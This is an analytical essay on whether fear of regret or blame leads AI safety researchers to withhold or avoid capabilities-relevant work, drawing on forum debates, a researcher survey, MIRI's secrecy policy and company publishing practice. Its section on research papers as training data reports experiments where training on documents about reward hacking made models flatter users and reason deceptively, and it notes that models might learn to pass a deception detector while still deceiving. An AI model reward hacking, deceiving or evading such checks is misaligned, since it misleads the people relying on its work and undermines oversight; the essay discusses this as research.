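The longest reply to 307th came from Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, who disliked the essay's mocking tone but accepted that the downsides it described were real. He thought some were smaller than 307th believed, and was sceptical, for example, that good alignment research depends on access to the newest models. He also pointed out that AI companies and famous researchers would probably make less progress if fewer people joined them, and that this would benefit anyone who wants more time.

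Byrnes concluded that people should weigh each case separately. An investor in AI companies should ask what would happen if she weren't there, and whether she has any influence over the companies she funds. An interpretability researcher should weigh the costs and benefits of doing the work, and then those of publishing it.

Byrnes also thinks people should clearly keep an idea to themselves if it is about how intelligence works and anyone who builds a general AI will have to discover it along the way. A researcher with such an idea can keep thinking about it privately, then discuss the research that depends on it once someone else has published the idea. He says he often makes this choice himself.

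This does little harm if she can do most of the useful safety work alone. It does more harm if the work needs many people, because none of them can start until someone else publishes the idea. If that happens three years later, the field gains up to three years before others can use the idea for capabilities, but other safety researchers lose three years of building on it. In the model with 26 years, this loss appears to be worst when the safety work has to be done step by step.

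307th replied that most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines and asked only how to reduce AI risk. Byrnes objected that shortening timelines also affects the risk. Some work makes AI much safer while shortening timelines very slightly, and other work shortens them a lot for almost no benefit. A researcher who ignores timelines can't tell which kind she is doing.

307th defended the position by saying that the value of slowing AI down is so hard to settle that people should look instead at the downsides of withdrawal, which are too great on almost any view. Byrnes has the stronger argument. Someone who accepts the 26-year model would think the downsides are worth accepting, and 307th can't show that she is wrong without discussing how much the time is worth.

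Another commenter argued that it is safer to err on the side of caution. Some researchers think alignment mainly needs theory, while others think it needs experiments on powerful models. If everyone listens to the theorists and they are wrong, alignment experiments will slow down, but capabilities research will slow down even more. If everyone ignores them and they are right, capabilities will have advanced for the sake of less useful alignment work.

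This would be a good argument for a pause that covered everyone, but it is weaker when only worried people hold back. Suppose 200 people run alignment experiments and 10,000 work on capabilities (these numbers are invented). If 100 people left each group out of concern about AI risk, alignment experiments would lose half their researchers and capabilities research would lose 1%.

### Fear as an explanation

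In the comments, 307th suggested three psychological reasons for withdrawal. The first is loss aversion, in which people fear making AI risk worse more than they look forward to reducing it. The second is that people seem responsible for a problem once they do something connected with it. 307th calls this status quo bias, but it is closer to omission bias.

The third reason is that fear changes what people believe. The effects of any one person's work on AI risk are indirect and uncertain, and 307th thinks frightened people doubt the benefits and readily believe in the harms. For example, they find it far-fetched that capabilities researchers who worry about AI could get others to take the risk seriously, but plausible that a single capabilities paper could shorten timelines.

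Similarly, in the vaccination experiments, reminding students of missing information made them less willing to vaccinate. But the two chains of events in 307th's example aren't equally uncertain. A capabilities paper gives other engineers a method they can use at once, while a worried capabilities researcher has to earn a reputation, speak out, persuade politicians, and hope that they pass a law that works. It may be reasonable to doubt the second chain more.

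307th based these explanations on personal experience of arguing with people and gave no data. Byrnes proposed two other explanations that don't require any fear of regret. Some people may follow a rule like the doctor's "first, do no harm", and some may think it hypocritical to build powerful AI during the week and campaign against it at the weekend.

The idea that fear changes beliefs is the most important of the three because, if it is true, the bias would be very hard to detect. A researcher who withholds a paper because she expects it to do more harm than good seems to be making an honest estimate, and she may well be sincere. But if fear has made the harm look more likely to her than the evidence justifies, her decision is still distorted.

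Byrnes's account of his decisions shows how little feedback there is to correct such a mistake. He publishes some ideas and withholds others, finds the choice stressful, and says he never knows "(and never will know)" whether he decided correctly.

### What alignment researchers told AE Studio

In early 2024, AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 people in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes the results. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, which the company posted that September, gives percentages for two of the questions.

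About 70% of the alignment researchers disagreed that people should not do alignment research that might advance capabilities. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. The researchers also estimated what the alignment community as a whole believed, and on both questions they expected their colleagues to be significantly more hostile to capabilities than they were.

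This counts against 307th's claim that withdrawal was becoming an entrenched principle, at least by the following year. But the first statement is very broad, since almost any useful research has some chance of advancing capabilities. A researcher who shelved half her ideas out of caution could still disagree with it, because following it would have meant shelving all of them.

More than 60% of the researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so they didn't reject the rule out of a desire for AI to advance quickly. AE Studio suggests they thought capabilities research was moving so fast that alignment work could hardly add to it. This is only the company's interpretation, and it fits the company's own view that alignment research and capabilities can advance together.

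The gap between what researchers believed and what they expected others to believe matters more to the question of fear. A researcher who thinks her colleagues disapprove of work that might advance capabilities may expect them to blame her for doing it. If she's wrong about them, she could give up a useful project to avoid criticism that would never come. Her colleagues might do the same because they are wrong about her, and each person's silence would then make the others more confident that the disapproval is real.

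The survey can't show that this happens, because it didn't ask about blame or about projects that people had given up. There are at least three other explanations for the gap:

- Researchers may have thought of the people who write most about the subject, such as those 307th quotes, and these people may be stricter than the typical researcher.
- They may have seen their colleagues as gloomier in general. They also wrongly expected most of them to predict human-level AI within five years, and underestimated how optimistic they were about progress on alignment.
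- The people who answered may have been more relaxed about capabilities than the rest of the field. If so, the predictions could have been closer to the truth than the survey suggests.

The third explanation depends on who took part. AE Studio recruited people through posts on LessWrong and a similar forum for effective altruists, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. A reader who quit the survey halfway through thought it was too long and that busy, experienced researchers would have ignored it. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment researchers were funded and about 75% had worked in the field for more than a year. The sample also included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Still, most of the researchers were under 30. Two people also found the questions about capabilities unclear.

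If the strictest people in the field also hire and fund researchers, a young researcher may be right to expect blame even though most of her colleagues would not blame her. The survey did not compare people's predictions of blame with the views of those who could affect their careers.

AE Studio also found that fewer than 15% of alignment researchers had a strong taste for risk, and that alignment researchers were more sensitive to negative emotions than the general population. AE Studio suggests, plausibly, that these traits may stop people from doing bold work. But most of the answers about risk were near the middle of the scale, which doesn't suggest that alignment researchers are unusually timid. A more informative test would be whether the least adventurous researchers gave up more projects they considered worthwhile.

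Views may have changed since 2024, and people still seem unsure what their colleagues think. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, which asked a panel of 15 alignment researchers about a set of disputed questions, reports that many people had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood on those questions.

### Did the field act too readily?

The history of AI companies suggests that safety researchers have often been too willing to act. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes this case in *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective on alignment research. He argues that the field planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but then did a lot to advance capabilities at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

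His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers from a model, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. Safety researchers such as Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike worked on RLHF as a first step towards methods that would let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. They first used it to train simple behaviours in toy environments, then applied it to language models.

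RLHF also proved useful for making products. At OpenAI, it led to InstructGPT, a language model that followed instructions better than earlier ones. OpenAI's WebGPT project let a model search the internet. Ngo remembers hearing that this was alignment work because a model that can look things up will be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. ChatGPT later drew on both, and a researcher on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

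Christiano defended his work on RLHF in a 2023 assessment, which Ngo quotes. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations, without RLHF. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an "overhang" of AI abilities that nobody had yet brought out. People would then have underestimated AI for longer, he said, and progress would have been slower at first but faster and more abrupt later.

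Ngo disputes both claims. Against the first, he cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. This would be strong evidence that RLHF added something if the larger model had already been trained on examples of good answers. Ngo adds in brackets that it had, but the passage he quotes from OpenAI mentions only GPT-3, and a comparison with an ordinary GPT-3 would be a weak test of Christiano's claim. Ngo also reports another researcher's objection: Beth Barnes argued that the smaller model had probably learned to please the particular people rating it.

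Ngo has a stronger argument against the second claim. Someone who wants to improve algorithms can say that the supply of computer chips will limit progress anyway, so better algorithms now will only make later progress smoother. Someone who wants to make more chips can say the same about algorithms. Each argument might be right on its own, but if people act on both, neither limit remains. He adds that nobody can refute the argument about chips, because its supporters can always imagine a history that would have been worse than the real one.

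People also excused their work by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't. Ngo replies that the "someone else" was often another safety researcher who was saying the same thing. Suppose three teams could each develop a technique, and each correctly believes that if it holds back, another team will finish it a month later. Each team's counterfactual impact is then one month. But if all three held back, the technique might arrive years later, so an estimate that is accurate for each team can be a bad guide for the group.

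*The case for a negative alignment tax* gives a much more favourable account of RLHF. An alignment tax is the extra cost of making a system aligned, including any loss of performance. AE Studio thinks RLHF has a negative tax because it makes models both less toxic and more useful. Companies that care little about AI risk therefore have a reason to adopt it. The post quotes Anthropic researchers, who found in 2022 that RLHF improved the abilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

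A commenter on that post doubted that the safety part of the training made the models more useful. RLHF can reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and a company that rewarded only helpfulness would probably lose no performance. If that's right, the field helped create a technique that any company would want without giving companies a reason to use it safely.

Ngo's history has weaknesses as evidence because he relies partly on memory and private conversations, and he infers other people's motives from their actions. He had said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unwilling to hold back a paper, but he withdrew that example after readers pointed him to further evidence. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising very capable AI, replied that they strongly disagreed on some points, but that a more detailed case on others could lead them to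 change careers.

Ngo complains that safety researchers achieved nearly the opposite of what they had planned, and that this makes their judgement hard to trust. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up capabilities was bad for the world. A reader who thinks AI progress has been good so far can accept most of his history without thinking that anyone should have held back.

### How both charges could be true

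307th and Ngo are largely describing different people. Suppose that 90 out of 100 safety researchers give up work that might advance capabilities, while the other ten take jobs developing a technique like RLHF. The world still gets the technique, because one successful team is enough to release it, but loses whatever safety work the 90 would have done.

Both also think uncertainty lets people believe what suits them. 307th thinks frightened people exaggerate uncertain harms, while Ngo thinks ambitious people exaggerate uncertain benefits. If the same project can look harmful to frightened people and beneficial to ambitious ones, those who go ahead with it will tend to be people who underestimate the harm.

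Fear also played a part in Ngo's history, but mostly by stopping people from criticising AI companies. He discovered that he had strongly downvoted a post on this subject years earlier, he thinks because he was scared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. He also says that researchers gave powerful people the benefit of the doubt for too long. If he is right, the field was willing to build things but afraid to object to them, so calling it either too cautious or too willing to act would be misleading.

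### Rewards for acting

Publishing a paper makes researchers easy to blame for it, but also easy to reward. *Who aligns the alignment researchers* argues that incentives draw both researchers and organisations towards capabilities work, though the effect is clearer for organisations. The funding organisations can get then affects which jobs are open to researchers.

Ngo says that money, prestige and being close to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He thinks many people in the field want to do something that feels important, so they prefer arguments that let them do it. This resembles the fear of having done nothing, which can make a regret-averse person act. That fear would be hard to separate from ambition, since the same job can satisfy both.

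Someone who holds back gets no such reward. Jan, a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague, described an example in a comment on Ngo's post. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out intermediate steps. The members thought these were easy ways to advance capabilities, so they wrote nothing about them and went back to theory. Jan believes that publishing would have made them richer and better known. Instead, the group had trouble keeping people and getting funding for the next few years, though funding has increased since 2026.

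He concluded that a person gets about "zero credit for steps not taken". That seems hard to change, because anyone can claim to have had a brilliant idea and kept quiet about it. One reader suggested that researchers could publish a hash of each idea, a short code calculated from a text. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but the researcher can release the text later and prove that it existed when the hash was published. Others replied that proving an idea was any good would take a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments, and that having the idea is often a small part of the work.

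Publishing also matters for a researcher's reputation. A commenter on 307th's essay thought that MIRI had lost its leading role in AI safety partly because it had published little of importance since the mid-2010s. AE Studio suspects that alignment researchers favour interpretability and tests of what models can do partly because progress in these areas is measurable and prestigious. Such incentives could draw researchers towards publishable work even when less visible work would do more for safety.

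Jan thinks rewards affect beliefs as well as choices. In his experience, few people decide to endanger the world for money. Instead, people gradually come to believe that the well-paid work is harmless or even helpful, and intelligent people find better arguments for it. But another commenter turned down a capabilities job that they estimated would pay ten times as much as their current one, because they didn't want to die.

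Researchers usually receive the rewards of publishing sooner than the blame. A paper can lead to a job or a grant within months, while any disaster it contributes to may be years away and may never be traced back to it. A researcher who cares mostly about the near future could therefore be more eager to publish than she should be, even if she would deeply regret a disaster. This is an inference, and the incentives would be different in a group that criticises its members as soon as they publish.

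### Separating fear from an honest estimate

When a researcher turns down a project, fear and an honest estimate of net harm lead to different predictions about what else she would do:

| Situation | If fear of regret or blame decides | If an accurate estimate of net harm decides |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the project would do more good than harm | She may still turn it down | She is willing to do it |
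| A stranger offers to do the project in her place | She is relieved | She still wants to stop it |
| She learns that her colleagues wouldn't blame her | She becomes more willing | She still refuses |
| She judges two equally well-supported stories about the project, one ending in harm and one in benefit | She may find the harmful one more likely | She finds them equally likely |

The results of each comparison could have other explanations. A researcher could turn down a useful project because she has a better one, so a study would have to ask what she did with the time. She might let a stranger go ahead because she can't do anything about it. And if she learns that her colleagues wouldn't blame her, she may infer that they have good reasons to think the project is safe. A study could separate the effect of blame from the effect of beliefs about safety by telling some researchers how much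 blame to expect and others how much harm their colleagues expect.

Only the comparison between two stories could detect fear that has already changed her beliefs. It would also detect the opposite problem. If ambitious researchers consistently found the story with the good ending more likely, that would support Ngo's account.

Researchers could also record each idea they withhold or publish, along with the effects they expect, and check the predictions a few years later. It would suggest excessive fear if the withheld ideas usually did much less damage than expected once others published them, and excessive confidence if the published ideas usually advanced capabilities more than predicted. The test for excessive fear works only for withheld ideas that someone else eventually publishes.

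No known study has made any of these comparisons with safety researchers. The ACS group's decision is consistent with an honest estimate, since the members expected their ideas to advance capabilities and gave up fame and money by keeping quiet, but it is also consistent with a fear of having caused harm. Someone who builds a model in which two years are decisive has given a reason that other people can check, though fear could still have influenced the model.

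Geoffrey Irving came closer to describing a conflict between his feelings and his estimate of the benefits and risks. After working on language models at OpenAI and DeepMind, he joined the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. In a passage Ngo quotes, Irving says safety work inside AI companies makes AI safer but also speeds up AI progress. He thinks the arguments that the benefits outweigh the risks are correct in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". The unease seems to have mattered to him even where he accepted the arguments, although he may also have doubted that they applied to his own work.

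## Does fear of regret make safety researchers too secretive?

Some safety researchers have kept work private with little evidence that it was dangerous. At one organisation, worry about publishing stopped people from following up their own ideas. But there are good reasons for secrecy unrelated to regret, and AI companies also have commercial reasons.

### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

In November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 Update*, written mostly in the voice of Nate Soares, explains why.

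MIRI's researchers wanted a theory of how to build AI systems that people could understand and direct, but they couldn't predict whether it would also help capabilities. They explained why by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so people know how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, so its discoverer could safely share it with everyone. Probability theory can't recognise a photograph of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If MIRI's theory turned out to be like probability theory, publishing it might do harm, and the researchers might not know for years.

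They also had reasons unrelated to danger. They thought their half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders and that writing them up would slow the research down.

The researchers also said that worry was holding back their thinking, and that many of them would "flinch away" from an insight if they hadn't yet worked out how it might affect capabilities. They said they could think more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared without a long approval process. According to the update, this helped even when the fears later seemed "paranoid or silly".

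This is unusually direct evidence that fear was affecting research. Withholding a finished paper may reflect a correct estimate of its harm, but people who avoid a thought haven't estimated its harm at all. Still, the researchers didn't say whether they feared regret, blame or the disaster itself. Seclusion may also have helped for other reasons. They again reported large benefits in 2020, when many of them moved to shared houses in quiet areas because of the pandemic.

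Secrecy partly relieved the fear, because it let people pursue ideas they would otherwise have avoided. But it also made not publishing the default. Publishing now required a decision and a reason, so a harmless result could stay private simply because nobody got round to releasing it.

MIRI's staff expected their secrecy policy to have substantial drawbacks, including more trouble with hiring, fundraising and getting feedback from outsiders. They wrote that these drawbacks had kept them from adopting the policy years earlier, when they needed money and outreach more. That suggests they were weighing the drawbacks against the benefits, although fear could still have made the benefits look larger than they were.

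### What the secrecy cost

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Most of MIRI's other research also remained private by default, and the update did not assess that policy. By 2024, MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of technical alignment research, and was trying to persuade governments to shut down the development of the most powerful AI systems.

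The secret ideas led nowhere, so they probably weren't very dangerous. That doesn't prove the secrecy was a mistake, because nobody knew in 2018 that the ideas would fail, and plenty of public research fails too. The stronger criticism is that outsiders might have found the problems sooner if the research had been public.

Thomas Kwa, who worked on a later MIRI project from September 2022 to September 2023, says in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) that his team was "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). The fear was that Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was useful for both alignment and capabilities. If the team discussed its work with other alignment researchers, it might spread to them, then to OpenAI, and speed up capabilities there. Kwa thought the team had too little evidence for this and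 should have shared more.

The team could share its own ideas freely, but needed Soares's approval to share his. Since the project was meant to teach them to think like Soares, they could hardly tell whose ideas were whose. They would have needed a long conversation about where each part came from before sharing anything, and Kwa says this strongly discouraged them from sharing. Soares also kept most of his detailed ideas from the team, because he thought their chance of success was too low to justify the risk.

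When they did talk to another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa says hearing them earlier would have made him leave the project sooner. Kwa suggested instead working in public until the results become impressive, then going private. This rule assumes that a dangerous breakthrough would come in stages, with enough warning to stop publishing.

Kwa's teammate Jeremy Gillen told Bird Concept and colleagues that the security rules seemed "basically reasonable" to him. He had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life, although he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Kwa and Gillen disagree partly about how much danger to expect from work that hasn't yet succeeded.

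People outside MIRI had even less information. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* calls the secrecy understandable, but complains that in some areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried or why those attempts had failed. Other researchers could then waste years repeating the same mistakes. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* thought withholding most work might be reasonable when asking a few large donors for money, but was a poor way to raise it from the public. They suggested that MIRI could at least say how many hours it had spent on secret projects and the general kind of work involved.

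In his reply to 307th's essay, Steven Byrnes admitted that he couldn't tell whether MIRI was too cautious, because he didn't know the secrets. Excessive secrecy is hard to correct because the only people who can check whether the ideas are dangerous are the insiders whose judgement is in question.

### The debate over interpretability

Most interpretability researchers face a narrower decision than MIRI did, because they are usually deciding whether to publish a particular method or finding. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* argues that publishing is good unless it advances capabilities more than alignment. Other people can correct the work and build on it, newcomers can learn from it, and the researcher can use it to get a job. It also argues that researchers take more care over work they expect others to read.

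One argument against publishing safety research is that most people in machine learning care more about capabilities than alignment, so a widely read paper will mostly reach people who want to build stronger models. Another is that if developers train models against a published tool for detecting deception, the models may learn to pass its test while still deceiving people in ways it doesn't cover.

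The authors think a few papers will have most of the impact, good or bad, so someone who has published five minor findings without harm can't assume that a major one will be safe. This also suggests saving most of the caution for major findings. They think a beginner's first project is very unlikely to do a lot of harm, but they had seen beginners paralysed by the fear that it would.

How much harm secrecy does depends on how interpretability makes progress. If one brilliant idea could solve it, a small group might find that idea in private. But 1a3orn, a writer quoted by one commenter, compared interpretability tools to cars and guns, which became good because people used them and made thousands of small improvements. 1a3orn was willing to accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. Another commenter, James Payor, thought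 a well-known set of interpretability papers was excellent but that publishing it had probably been quite harmful. He preferred to share such work within trusted groups.

Two contributors suggested, without offering data, that the caution came from something other than estimates of harm. One, who gave only the name Richard, suspected that objections to publishing came more from moral rules than from expected impact. The other, a commenter, thought LessWrong rewarded caution about capabilities more than was reasonable, in which case a researcher could gain approval there by withholding a paper.

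Soares wanted risky findings kept private but thought interpretability researchers should share freely with one another. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he wrote that he mainly wanted people to acknowledge the trade-off, and that the reasons for secrecy might not outweigh the reasons for sharing.

Interpretability researchers have continued to publish. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a public guide to the problems the field still needs to solve. Its writers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and other organisations, and included Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper, who had both contributed opinions to the 2023 post. This makes it hard to argue that fear has silenced interpretability researchers as a whole, though they may have withheld individual papers that we can't count.

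### Waiting to learn more

A researcher can't undo publication, so she may want to wait even if she expects publishing to do more good than harm. In the earlier example, publishing the interpretability method had a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and an expected value of 2.8. If she could find out first whether it would help or harm, she would publish only if it would help, which would raise the expected value to 0.6 × 10 = 6.

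Suppose a year's delay makes the paper's effects, good or bad, 10% smaller. Waiting is then worth 5.4 if she learns the answer, and 2.52 if she learns nothing and publishes anyway. She should wait if she has more than about a 10% chance of learning the answer during the year. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and it doesn't depend on how she would feel about a mistake.

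Delaying publication preserves the option to publish later, but that option is valuable only if the researcher can learn something while she waits. If the danger will become clear only once other people build on the method, withholding the paper for a year won't help her judge it. A researcher who says she is keeping her options open should be able to say what she expects to learn and when she will decide. Otherwise she may be withholding the paper permanently without admitting it.

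MIRI gave option value as one reason for its policy, since future staff would be better able to judge what to release and to whom. In the same document, MIRI acknowledged that releasing work late leaves others less time to build on it, and that someone else may waste effort rediscovering it.

A researcher can learn more about a method by showing it to a few people first. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* describes sharing work with progressively larger audiences, from a private document to a LessWrong post, a public preprint and finally a conference paper. Trusted colleagues could try to use the method to improve a model and report back before she shows it to anyone else. She still needs to be careful at each step, because even a forum post can go viral.

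Some harms are hard to foresee however long a researcher waits before publishing. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that the methods used to stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing political history. They report that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A researcher who had thought only about capabilities would have missed this danger.

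Ball and Hackemann ask alignment researchers to think about misuse, and call for better audits and more competition between models. They don't want the research to stop. Their evidence is a reason to consider more kinds of harm before publishing, but secrecy now would do little about methods that governments and companies already have.

### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe another reason for caution in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If several people can each release something on their own, the most optimistic of them effectively decides for everyone.

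Suppose five researchers have the same dangerous result, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there's about a 67% chance that at least one releases it. With ten researchers, that chance rises to about 89%. Each should therefore be more reluctant to publish than her own judgement suggests, especially if she knows that others have the same result and have kept quiet.

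The calculation assumes that the five researchers' mistakes are independent. If they all rely on the same faulty argument, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a release falls towards 20%. The calculation also assumes that all five have the result, but someone who is the only researcher with a method has no group to defer to.

The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when one person can block a release. Suppose a paper is safe and useful, but five reviewers must all approve it, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly objecting. The paper then has a 67% chance of staying private. Meanwhile, developers may release models with a flaw that the paper would have helped them fix.

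If the five people vote and follow the majority, the group makes a mistake only if at least three of them are wrong. The chance of this is about 6%, whether the mistake is releasing a dangerous paper or blocking a safe one. The curse is therefore a better argument for deciding together than for staying silent. Voting is difficult, though, because researchers may have to reveal a dangerous result to find out who else has it.

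### Research papers as training data

Since 2025, safety researchers have worried more about how their papers might affect the AI models trained on them. Companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which includes papers about AI systems that lie, cheat or resist control. A model trained on many such accounts might become more likely to behave that way. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, calls this "self-fulfilling misalignment".

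Researchers at Anthropic tested part of this idea in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means finding a way to score well without doing the intended task. The researchers generated documents describing Anthropic's model Claude as a frequent reward hacker, without including examples for a model to copy. Further training on these documents made models more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively. But the kind of training companies normally do before releasing a model removed the most severe behaviour.

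Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch for *Alignment Pretraining*. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions noticeably more often in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them.

These experiments make the worry credible, but they don't show that one more paper would matter. The researchers added large numbers of artificial documents, whereas a real paper would be one document among decades of novels, films and news stories about dangerous machines. The models were also much smaller than those leading companies sell.

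Developers can also reduce the risk without secrecy by removing such papers from the training data, and authors can make this easier by including a standard code that developers can search for. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* warns that no filter will catch everything. Even so, the fall from 45% to 9% suggests that developers could greatly reduce the risk by adding better examples.

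Withholding the papers would also leave people less able to notice and fix misbehaviour. It would have prevented this discussion, since the experiments are published accounts of how to make a model misbehave. A researcher might reasonably publish what she found but leave out thousands of sample transcripts, which could make up far more of the training data than the paper itself.

### Secrecy at companies

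At a frontier developer, someone other than the researcher may decide whether to publish. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former employees, and notes that its explanations are partly speculative. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, who worked there, said most of its research on existential risk was published. Both could be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical problems such as abuse and hate speech.

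Companies have commercial reasons to keep safety research private. Safer models are often more useful, so a new technique can be a competitive advantage. A company that has privately solved a safety problem may also gain customers if a new law requires a solution. And a paper about an unsolved problem can make a company's products look bad. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said he had met resistance on several projects when trying to publish research that drew attention to existential risk.

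The post also cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers and required researchers to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.

A six-month embargo on publishing research fits commercial motives better than fear of a disaster. Six months can protect a lead over a competitor, but a result that could help someone build a dangerous system would usually still be dangerous six months later. A short delay makes sense for some security problems. For example, a researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards might keep it private until the company has fixed the weakness.

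Some work goes unpublished for ordinary reasons. A lead researcher at Anthropic said that people there were generally very free to publish, but teams weighed the usefulness of a paper against the effort of writing it. Small engineering improvements may also seem too minor for a paper, even if they are useful together.

We might be able to tell these motives apart by looking at what companies share privately. A company worried only about misuse should be willing to give a safety technique to a competitor's safety team under a confidentiality agreement, while a company protecting its commercial advantage would refuse. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The public description of the agreement doesn't appear to cover techniques for fixing these problems, so we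 can't use it to determine which motive applies.

None of these accounts is good evidence of regret aversion. If a researcher wants to publish and a manager refuses because the paper would embarrass the company, the researcher's fear of regret plays no part in the decision. The manager may fear blame, but losing customers would also be a real cost to the company.

### Self-censorship in other sciences

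Scientists in other fields also hold back research they think could do harm. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial Motives Underlie Scientific Censorship by Scientists*, define scientific censorship as trying to keep ideas from an audience for reasons other than poor quality. They argue that scientists often do this themselves, to protect their own careers, to be kind to colleagues, or to protect groups that the findings might harm.

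The review by Clark and colleagues supports the idea that self-protection and concern for others can both lead researchers to stay silent. But it relies on other people's evidence, much of it about controversial social science, where the feared harm is usually prejudice against a group. AI research can carry a different risk, because a paper that helps someone build a stronger AI system could do harm even if every reader interpreted it correctly. Clark and colleagues also accept that the benefits of censorship may sometimes outweigh its harms, and complain that few people have measured either.

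A related study measured one possible mistake, overestimating how harmfully people will react to research. In *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence* (2023), Clark, Graso and colleagues asked American adults how other people would react to six sets of controversial findings in behavioural science. Participants overestimated harmful reactions and underestimated helpful ones, even when they could earn money for accuracy. Those who overestimated harm more also tended to show more support for censoring research.

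If safety researchers make the same mistake, they could withhold too much while sincerely trying to protect the public. The result may not carry over, because safety researchers know far more about AI than those participants knew about behavioural science. To check, researchers could guess how capabilities and safety teams used interpretability papers that are several years old and whose history they don't know. This would be quicker than recording new predictions.

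## Does fear of regret lead researchers to refuse roles where they could do more good?

Some people would refuse a job even if they expected to do more good by taking it. Refusing can look like regret aversion, but the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that it is sometimes right. His example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973) resembles the choice a safety researcher faces when a frontier developer offers her a job.

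### A chemist and a weapons laboratory

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor and he can't find work, so his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue without him. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and would probably push the research faster. The older chemist wants George to take the job partly because the other candidate's enthusiasm alarms him.

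If George accepts, his family will be better off and the weapons research will probably go more slowly. Williams says utilitarians, who judge a choice by how much happiness or suffering it causes, would find it obvious that George should accept, but Williams thinks they would be wrong.

Williams traces the mistake to an idea he calls negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does himself, so he would be responsible for the extra weapons his rival would develop. Williams objects that the rival has plans of his own, and that George's refusal gives the rival an opportunity but doesn't make him take it.

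Williams thinks integrity depends on acting from the commitments one takes most seriously, such as a cause, a career or another person. If George is committed to ending chemical warfare, utilitarians treat that commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, which he should set aside whenever doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. The overall result depends largely on what other people plan to do, so the presence of an eager rival could oblige George to work against the cause he has built his life around. Williams thinks it is absurd to demand this of him.

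This argument relies mainly on the difference between George's projects and his rival's, and little on the distinction between acting and not acting. Williams thinks that distinction matters but is too unclear to settle hard cases. Evidence of omission bias therefore doesn't refute him. George could accept that people excuse omissions too easily and still refuse to work on weapons.

### Why refusing isn't just squeamish

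A utilitarian might say that George is squeamish and would rather keep his hands clean than slow down the research. Williams admits that this charge can be unsettling, but he thinks it assumes what it is supposed to prove. George's bad feelings about the job express his belief that the work is wrong. Calling them squeamishness treats them like nausea, which he should put up with for other people's sake, without showing that his belief is false.

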